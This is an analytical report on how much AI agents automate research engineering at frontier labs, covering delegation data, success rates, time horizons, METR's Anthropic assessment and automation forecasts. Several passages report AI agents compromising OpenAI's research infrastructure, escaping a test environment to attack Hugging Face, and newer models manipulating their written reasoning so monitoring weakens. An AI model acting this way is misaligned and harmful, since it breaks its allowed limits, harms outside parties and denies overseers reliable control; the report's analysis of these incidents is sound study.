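The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it calls quite subjective. A list of what people do now could also miss what matters later. Agents may not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress by methods that look nothing like current research. But the list makes it easier to see which parts of the job a measurement covers, and OpenAI now uses it to sort the work its researchers give to agents.

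### How much work researchers hand over

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday is eight hours, so agents ran for about 25 hours for each day a person worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the figures include research engineers but don't separate them from other staff.

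Running time doesn't measure how much work agents do, so it doesn't show that they do three quarters of it. An agent might write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or it might run all night and produce nothing useful. Running time also rises when researchers run more agents at once, as more of them now do.

The kind of work has changed too. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and measured it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs.

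High-level planning was still a tiny share of the output. That share may understate agents' role in planning, because deciding what to research next takes very little text, just as it takes researchers little dedicated time. An agent's one-line suggestion could change a team's plans for a month and barely register in a count of tokens. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system is better evidence that agents have not taken over planning.

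Technical help is the clearest example of agents replacing work that people used to do for each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions altogether so that it could work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead.

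In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but the lab's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, and that alone would have allowed more experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links the company's best-known figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, to two changes. In 2025 its model Claude began to run code, where before it had only suggested code for engineers to copy and paste. In 2026 models began to work on their own for longer. Claude now writes much of the code, and engineers direct and review its work. This division of work would be a 3 or a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

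### How often agents succeed

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish a research task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

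Success varied even more by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. An agent monitoring a healthy run may only have to report that nothing is wrong, while serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and a mistake in it could affect millions of people.

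The figures also suggest that agents fail mainly for reasons other than task length. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46 percent would fall to 21 percent. Agents managed 35 percent. Either they recover from many of their mistakes, or they are better suited to some tasks than others, regardless of length. The gap between monitoring and serving code supports the second explanation. If it is right, agents could fully automate some tasks while remaining poor at others of the same length.

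In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions and measured difficulty by how long a person would probably have taken. The published success rates left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Agents probably do worse on work whose outcome is hard to establish, and if so, the rates overstate how well they do across the whole job.

The September rates also counted a task as successful if a researcher had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI calculated the November rates with an updated method that leaves out tasks where a researcher helped. These rates are therefore closer to what whole-role automation would require, but they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

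A bigger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, as OpenAI itself warns. Suppose agents succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, and never improve. If 26 percent of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate will be 23 percent. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 72 percent of the delegated tasks are easy, it will be 46 percent. OpenAI measured these same two rates for the shorter tasks, but in this hypothetical example the rate doubles only because researchers changed which tasks they delegated.

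The table may well understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI says that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks, and they may also be giving agents harder tasks within each band. Separating the agents' improvement from changes in task difficulty would require repeating a fixed set of tasks each month. The rates also exclude tasks that researchers never delegate. If researchers delegated half of all their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, for example, agents would have completed 23 percent of the total unaided.

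METR met the same difficulty when it repeated its trial of open-source developers, whom AI had slowed down in early 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that some of the same developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, while new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, and that the true gain could be much higher among the people and tasks that dropped out of the experiment. As AI becomes more useful, it may get harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

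Unreliable agents can be more useful when they check each other's work. In November, two OpenAI engineers described the Performance Factory, a system in which agents respond to alerts that ChatGPT has slowed down. The agents look for the cause, and an adversarial review tests their diagnosis before any repair. The engineers call fixing the fault "the hard part", which fits with the 25 percent success rate for serving code. Agents seem to be better at finding problems in this kind of software than at fixing them.

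### Time horizons

METR avoids the problem of researchers' choices by giving each model the same tasks. It first times skilled people doing the tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it completes in half of its attempts.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

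A 27-hour horizon is hard to reconcile with the success rates at OpenAI. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a model with that horizon would complete about 86 percent of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours. Constant risk is a simplification, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Weaker models are also an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI's researchers had access to models at least as good as the public ones.

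Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. METR's tasks have a clear goal and an answer that can be checked, while a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a vague request that depends on decisions the team made months ago and never wrote down. Epoch AI similarly criticizes time horizons because the tasks used to measure them leave out work such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. The two measures also define success differently. An agent at OpenAI that finished the work after one hint from a researcher would not count as having succeeded unaided.

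OpenAI's rates come from the job itself, so they better show how much of it agents do now. METR's time horizons are more useful for tracking how quickly models are improving, because researchers can't change the result by delegating different work. Neither number means that agents have automated tasks of the stated length, because someone still has to check every result from a model that fails half the time. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

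### Work that needs judgement

Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when an attempt succeeds. This has worked well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where the results may take months to show whether the choice was right.

METR's November update included two tests of this kind of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. The evaluation-design test matters more here because building evaluations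 is an ordinary part of a research engineer's job. It is also a strict test, since METR's staff are specialists in designing evaluations and would probably be disappointed by most people's ideas too.

The same update therefore found that models matched skilled people at coding but failed to design one useful evaluation. Both results can be true if progress on tasks that a computer can score carries over only slowly to other tasks. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Newsroom America, treats how much progress carries over as the central question. Kapoor, who doubts that AI will replace software engineers, told the magazine that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

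### How far each phase has gone

The levels below place the six phases roughly on Epoch AI's scale. They are estimates based on the measurements above, not Epoch AI's own ratings. Individual tasks can be well above or below the level for their phase.

| Phase | Rough level | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | 1 to 2 | Choose the problems and divide up the computing power |
| Design | 2 to 3 | Supply most of the new ideas |
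| Build | 3 to 4 | Direct the work and review the code |
| Run | About 4 for monitoring | Deal with problems that agents miss or cannot fix |
| Analyse | 2 to 3 | Check that the results support the conclusion |
| Communicate | 2 to 3 | Check the claims and answer for the result |

The levels for design, analysis and communication are the least certain. METR's failed evaluations alone would justify a 1 or a 2 for design, but they cover only one kind of design work. Scoring philosophical arguments is weak evidence about analysis because it is only loosely related to interpreting an experiment. There is little direct evidence about communication. An agent can draft a report in minutes, but a team that can't trust it will have to look at the data again.

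Monitoring is the task closest to full automation, but agents still needed help or failed about a fifth of the time. A lab therefore still needs an engineer for monitoring unless it can predict which cases will go wrong or missed problems cost little, and on the largest training runs missed problems are very expensive.

AI agents now do large parts of nearly every coding and operations task in research engineering, and people mostly supervise. Under a wider definition of the role that includes choosing experiments and judging results, people still do some of the most important tasks largely themselves.

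### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents do this much, a lab should be improving its models faster than before. METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

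METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates how uncertain the result is. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, which makes further progress harder to measure. METR settled on a rate about 2 times the earlier one, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3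 or 3 times.

Including unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results for public models alone could be explained by Anthropic making one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improving at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. METR's result surprised many people, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

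METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's guess that AI alone would be speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, so that figure is less precise than it looks.

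The public can't check much of this because Anthropic's redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR quotes the company as saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to accept this conclusion, one of METR's most important, largely on trust.

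Other details affect how far that trust should go. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions. Still, METR did disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

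The case for a substantial acceleration seems fairly strong so far, since even the less favourable analyses show some acceleration. The case that AI caused most of it is weaker. Even if AI did, that wouldn't mean agents had replaced the people doing the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" and that such contributions could come soon.

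## Would AI labs automate faster than earlier employers?

Once agents can do all of a research engineer's work, AI labs will probably come to rely on them within months rather than decades. Physical equipment, union contracts and nervous customers did much to slow earlier employers, but they matter little inside a lab. Labs do face other obstacles, including a shortage of chips, and a lab could hand the work to agents long before it stopped employing the engineers.

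### Installing the machines

AT&T had to put a switch in every exchange, and owners of old elevators and airliners kept them in service for years after better ones went on sale. An AI agent is software, so a lab that has trained a better model can offer it to all its staff on the same day, on the computers they already use.

AT&T made its own machines and employed most of the country's telephone operators, but it still had to pay for new equipment at every exchange, however small. A company that makes its own machines therefore won't necessarily automate quickly, even in a field with few employers.

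The labs are under more competitive pressure than AT&T was. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A Bell company needed two to three years to prepare one exchange. A lab that took that long to adopt a working substitute for its engineers would fall far behind.

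The best evidence of how fast agents spread inside a lab comes from OpenAI, which released its agent Codex in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the average employee still mostly used ChatGPT that August and did less than a tenth of their AI work, measured in tokens, with Codex. By December, the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex. Legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026, and they switched much faster once they began. Median use grew most in research, where it rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

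Codex therefore became the main AI tool for OpenAI's engineers about eight months after its release, and for its lawyers after about a year. Most of the machines in the historical cases took 10 to 20 years to become widely used. But the comparison favors OpenAI, because its employees were switching from one of the company's AI products to another, and the switch didn't require anyone to lose a job. The figures suggest that distribution would not delay a capable agent for long, but they don't show how soon managers would trust it with a whole role.

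*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that adoption was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI. This fits the idea that developers adopt their own technology first. OpenAI's staff also had unusually easy access to Codex, and presumably some encouragement to use it.

### What agents cost compared with engineers

In August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. By October this had risen to $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

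Anthropic advertised a research engineer job at $340,000 to $425,000 a year, or $1,360 to $1,700 a day over 250 working days. The median researcher's agents cost less than half an engineer's salary in August and about one and a half times that salary in October. The comparison is rough because salaries exclude shares and overheads, and list prices probably exceed what it costs OpenAI to run its own models. If shares and overheads doubled the cost of an engineer, the agents would have cost 70 to 90 percent as much as an engineer in October.

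AT&T waited to automate small exchanges until the machines cost less than the operators. OpenAI hasn't waited for agents to become cheaper than researchers, since it pays for both. In a survey of 101 people reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the cut also lasted three months, a team of six with agents would be worth at least as much to them as a team of ten without. Each person would have to get about 1.7 times as much done. (The respondents presumably didn't picture themselves among the four who left.)

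A lab also has less to gain than AT&T from cutting jobs to save wages, because it spends heavily on chips whether or not it employs an engineer to use them. Its more likely reason for taking people out of a process is that agents keep having to wait for them. If so, agents could take over most of the work while the number of engineers hardly changes.

### Work designed for people

To automate switching, AT&T also had to change its telephones, billing and directories. A research engineer's work is already on a computer, so an agent can read the same logs and edit the same code. If this keeps the fixed cost of automating each task close to zero, then once machines can do every task more cheaply than people, a lab has no reason to wait as AT&T did.

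Labs did have to rebuild some of their systems, because agents can misuse access that was safe to give to staff. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran isolated programs for training. Reinforcement learning training fell sharply while the service was down. OpenAI restored the service with many more restrictions, and teams had to change how they worked.

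This is the closest equivalent to replacing every telephone in a city. It took weeks rather than decades, but a lab may have to repeat it whenever its models get better at hacking.

### Unions, regulators and customers

New York's printers and the airlines' pilots could refuse a machine that already worked. Research engineers don't seem to have a union contract that gives them this power. They can threaten to leave for a competitor, but that threat will stop working once agents can do the engineers' work. For now, the engineers are choosing to use agents.

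Regulators had to approve changes to AT&T's prices and certify airliners to fly with two pilots. Labs currently decide for themselves which research tasks to give to agents, but this could change. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

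Such a law would have a real effect, though a small one by historical standards. If time horizons inside the labs follow METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 90-day wait would leave researchers with agents whose time horizons were, on average, about 43 percent shorter than those of the newest models.

Customers' trust matters less than it did for elevators, because users can't tell who debugged a chatbot's training run. But the lab itself has to trust the agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Labs monitor their agents partly by reading the reasoning the models write as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, because the newest models can manipulate that reasoning and can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing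 any.

Labs may not grow comfortable with agents the way elevator passengers got used to riding without an operator, because a more capable agent can do more damage and may be harder to monitor. Distrust could therefore delay the final stage of automation even if it has barely slowed the earlier ones.

### Scarce chips

OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

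Its November figures may already show this. Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in a comment on the forum LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*) that researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900 percent since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 treats this as evidence against METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A shortage of chips could explain the pattern, but researchers might also be running larger experiments or using agents for other work.

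Agents also need chips to run. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values researchers' usage at list prices. The median rose from $600 to $2,400 a day in about two months, which is consistent with monthly doubling. Six more doublings would take it above $150,000 a day. Growth in spending will almost certainly slow well before then, unless prices fall a great deal.

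A shortage of chips slows AI progress, but it doesn't necessarily protect jobs. Suppose a lab's ten engineers run a hundred experiments a month, the most its chips allow. If agents let each engineer run twice as many, five could run all hundred. AT&T kept hiring operators because people made more calls, but this lab can't run more experiments until it gets more chips.

The lab might still keep all ten engineers and have them think harder about which experiments to run, since a wasted experiment matters more when chips are scarce. That would help engineers whose judgement is better than the agents' but do little for those who mostly set up and monitor experiments that someone else has chosen.

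### Mistakes, responsibility and new tasks

Large training runs give labs a good reason to keep people as checkers. Suppose a run costs $100 million and an engineer costs $400,000 a year. The engineer is worth employing if they lower the chance of ruining one such run a year by just 0.4 percentage points. Even quite reliable agents might make enough mistakes for an engineer to do that. But if people started to introduce more errors than they caught, labs would have a financial reason to remove them.

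Someone also has to be responsible for the result. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Requiring the engineer's approval seems to be the lab's own choice, unlike requiring a radiologist to make the final reading of a scan. One engineer could approve fixes by many agents, so the need for someone responsible may save only a few jobs.

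Agents also create new work. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI suggests that labs may need to spend more time on replication and review as agents propose more model improvements. Telephone operators similarly kept the harder calls after a cutover, though there was less of this work to share among them.

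New tasks help engineers only while people do them better than agents, and that may not be long. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing around the start of September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. They still complained about agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

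Other employees may also take over some engineering tasks. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding.

### Deliberate delays

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work for safety reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, after a group of its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

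In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by about 2 percent.

The restriction therefore mostly moved research to other models. It may still have slowed progress by more than 2 percent, because experiments on older models are probably less useful and one week is too short to show the lasting effect. But the example suggests that a limit on one model won't leave a lab's chips idle.

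Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

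As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This wait postpones adoption directly, whereas the training delay postpones the arrival of a better agent. On METR's trend, researchers would then be using agents with time horizons about 8 percent shorter than those of the newest models.

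The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so the six waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Anthropic's measures a step in the right direction but would rather pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

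Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. But he also sees a case for training much smarter models quickly, because people may need them to defend against other AI systems. A lab that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so labs seem unlikely to delay for long unless competitors agree to do the same or governments require it.

The table compares the main causes of past delays with conditions at the labs in late 2026.

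| Cause of delay | Historical example | In an AI lab | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines not yet good enough | Big-city telephone exchanges before about 1917 | Carries over | Agents can't yet do the whole role |
| Equipment installed site by site | Telephone exchanges | Mostly vanishes | Staff can all get a new model at once |
| Cost against wages | Small telephone exchanges | Weakens | OpenAI already pays for agents as well as researchers |
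| Interdependent tasks | AT&T's telephones and billing | Weakens | The work is already on computers, but security may need rebuilding |
| Organised labour | Newspaper compositors | Mostly vanishes | Engineers seem to have no contract that lets them refuse agents |
| Regulators' permission | Flight engineers | Weakens, but could return | Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Customers' trust | Elevator operators | Carries over in another form | The lab has to trust its own agents |
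| Scarce materials | Wartime copper for telephone exchanges | Carries over | Agents and experiments compete for chips |
| A person must approve the result | Radiologists | Weakens | One engineer may be able to approve the work of many agents |

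## What dates do the evidence and forecasts suggest?

Prominent forecasts for automating AI research range from 2027 to about 2040. Dates based directly on the history of other jobs are mostly later and span more than half a century. The forecasts describe different events, so two people whose dates are ten years apart may not disagree.

### Adding the historical durations to a start date

Suppose agents that could do all of a research engineer's work appeared at the end of 2027. In the historical cases, employers took about 10 to 20 years to adopt a machine widely once it could do the job, which would put wide use in AI labs between 2037 and 2047. If we count from the earliest push-button elevators, the lag is about 60 years, which would move the date to 2087. A single telephone exchange took two to three years to prepare and a few minutes to switch over, which suggests 2030.

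The same history therefore supports both 2030 and 2087, depending on whether an AI lab is more like one telephone exchange or the whole Bell System. A lab seems much more like one exchange, though headcounts from the 1950s aren't enough to decide the question.

All these dates also assume that the agents exist by 2027, which is the hardest part to predict. A forecaster could also estimate that date from history, using the gap between the first machine of its kind and one good enough for the most demanding employers. The gap was 28 years for telephone switches (1889 to 1917), about 35 for power looms (1785 to the 1820s) and 58 for elevators (1892 to 1950). Anthropic's model began to run code for its engineers in 2025, and adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2053, 2060 and 2083. But compilers took over part of programmers' work in the 1950s, and if the count starts then, all three dates have already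 passed.

### Three events to forecast

The capability date is when agents can do every task in the role well enough that a lab could manage without people. The reliance date is when a lab actually stops depending on any human engineer. The payroll date is when employment in the role has fallen by about 90 percent.

A lab could pass the capability date without noticing, since it might need months of trials to learn whether it can trust agents with an expensive training run. After the reliance date, it might keep its engineers for years as safety staff or as backups in case the agents fail. The payroll date could even come first, if a lab dismissed people too early or gave them new job titles.

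Narayanan argues that people will keep the work between the tasks, which is a claim about the gap between what agents can do and how much people rely on them. A forecaster who accepts this could agree with every aggressive estimate of what agents will be able to do on a list of tasks and still expect labs to need engineers.

### Extrapolating OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI estimates that agents finished 23 percent of research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46 percent in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A simple calculation of the capability date extends a straight line through those two points, which reaches 100 percent in February 2028. The rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the line can't hold beyond that date.

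Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the success rate, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 90 percent has about 2.2, and 99 percent has about 4.6. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a steady rise in them never takes the success rate past 100 percent. On this scale, going from 90 to 99 percent takes about as much progress as going from 50 to 90, because agents have to fail a tenth as often.

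The figure for the shorter tasks rose from −1.21 to −0.16 in seven months, or 0.15 a month. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to rise the further 2.36 needed to reach 90 percent. The table gives the same calculation for both groups of tasks, using the rates that EconoTimes reported.

| Time the task would take a person | Log-odds in March | Log-odds in October | 90% success | 99% success |
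|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | −1.21 | −0.16 | 16 months (February 2028) | 32 months (June 2029) |
| 4 to 8 hours | −1.90 | −0.62 | 15 months (January 2028) | 28 months (February 2029) |

These dates are an illustration, not a forecast. The longer tasks reach 99 percent first because their log-odds rose faster. The two lines cross after about 14 months, after which agents would succeed more often at tasks that take a day than at tasks that take a morning. This probably means that at least one of the lines is wrong, though it could happen if researchers chose the longer tasks more carefully.

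Two measurements can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because a straight line fits any two points. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If half of the gain in log-odds came from researchers learning which tasks suit agents, the true pace would be half the measured pace, and every forecast wait would double. The shorter tasks would then reach 99 percent in early 2032. If researchers have instead been delegating harder work, the true dates are earlier than those in the table.

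Longer projects are a further problem. A month of full-time work contains about 27 six-hour tasks. If every task has to succeed and failures are independent, an agent with a 90 percent success rate would finish the month without a failure about 6 percent of the time, and one with a 99 percent success rate about 76 percent of the time. These success rates also leave out the decisions in a project that nobody assigns as tasks.

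METR's time horizons give a rough comparison. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach a working month in about August 2027 and a working year in about October 2028, though at only 50 percent reliability. It is unclear which length would amount to the whole job, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that perhaps no finite length would. It is also unclear whether the doublings will keep getting faster. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this assumption alone in the AI Futures Project's model could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

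### OpenAI's target

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes a system that would choose its own research questions and need less human input than today's agents. OpenAI says it would still work under human supervision.

OpenAI's target date is close to when the extrapolation above reaches 90 percent. That is weak confirmation, because OpenAI announced a goal without giving a probability of meeting it, and a company may pick a date to motivate its staff or impress investors. OpenAI said in September that it had met its earlier goal of an automated research intern, so dismissing the new goal would be a mistake. But a lab could have a supervised AI researcher on time without having reached the reliance date, since people would still supervise the researcher's work.

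### Extrapolating Anthropic's task ratings

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each lab divides its computing power. It includes a chart of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trends in Anthropic's data. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

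Narayanan points out that level 5, the top level of the chart, was still at 0 percent. Level 5 seems to mean that AI does a task with full autonomy. If "full automation" means level 5, there is no trend to extend yet, and the forecast has to assume that tasks will move from level 4 to level 5 about as readily as they moved up the lower levels. That might be true for monitoring a healthy training run, but there isn't much evidence either way for choosing a research direction.

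Todd's date is therefore best read as an estimate of when AI could do most of nearly every task under human supervision. That would greatly change how a lab works, but the lab could still employ research engineers to supervise the AI.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems rapidly automate their own development. In its latest estimate, from 10 November 2026, all the group's forecasters think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. Lifland and colleagues define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

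The definition describes a hypothetical choice that no lab has to make. A company could prefer AI alone to people alone and still get the best results from using both. When surveyed on how much of their team they would give up to keep their agents, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40 percent. The milestone would correspond roughly to an answer of 100 percent.

The group used several methods to reach its estimate:

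- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement, or "taste", gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's automation levels, as Todd did, gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027.

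The methods agree fairly well but are not independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's heavily redacted assessment of the company influenced them more than any other source.

The February 2027 figure deserves the least weight. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November. Keeping only the simulations that match such an unlikely result selects the model's most extreme runs, which may be extreme for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

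Its August update used a simpler calculation. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The method assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals until AI reaches the "Automated Coder" milestone, at which a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that the milestone would need u = 20. On those estimates, u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That would take about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028.

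The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for u, based on METR's trial with software developers. Starting from 1.04 would require 8.9 doublings and delay the milestone to about spring 2030. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 4, and starting from that value would bring the milestone forward to about September 2027. These dates are for coding only, so research engineering, which also includes analysing experiments, could take longer.

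### How much faster would researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra explains why doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI models improve because labs use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose that each used to supply half of the improvement. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is about four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to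 find, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain figure of about ten, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

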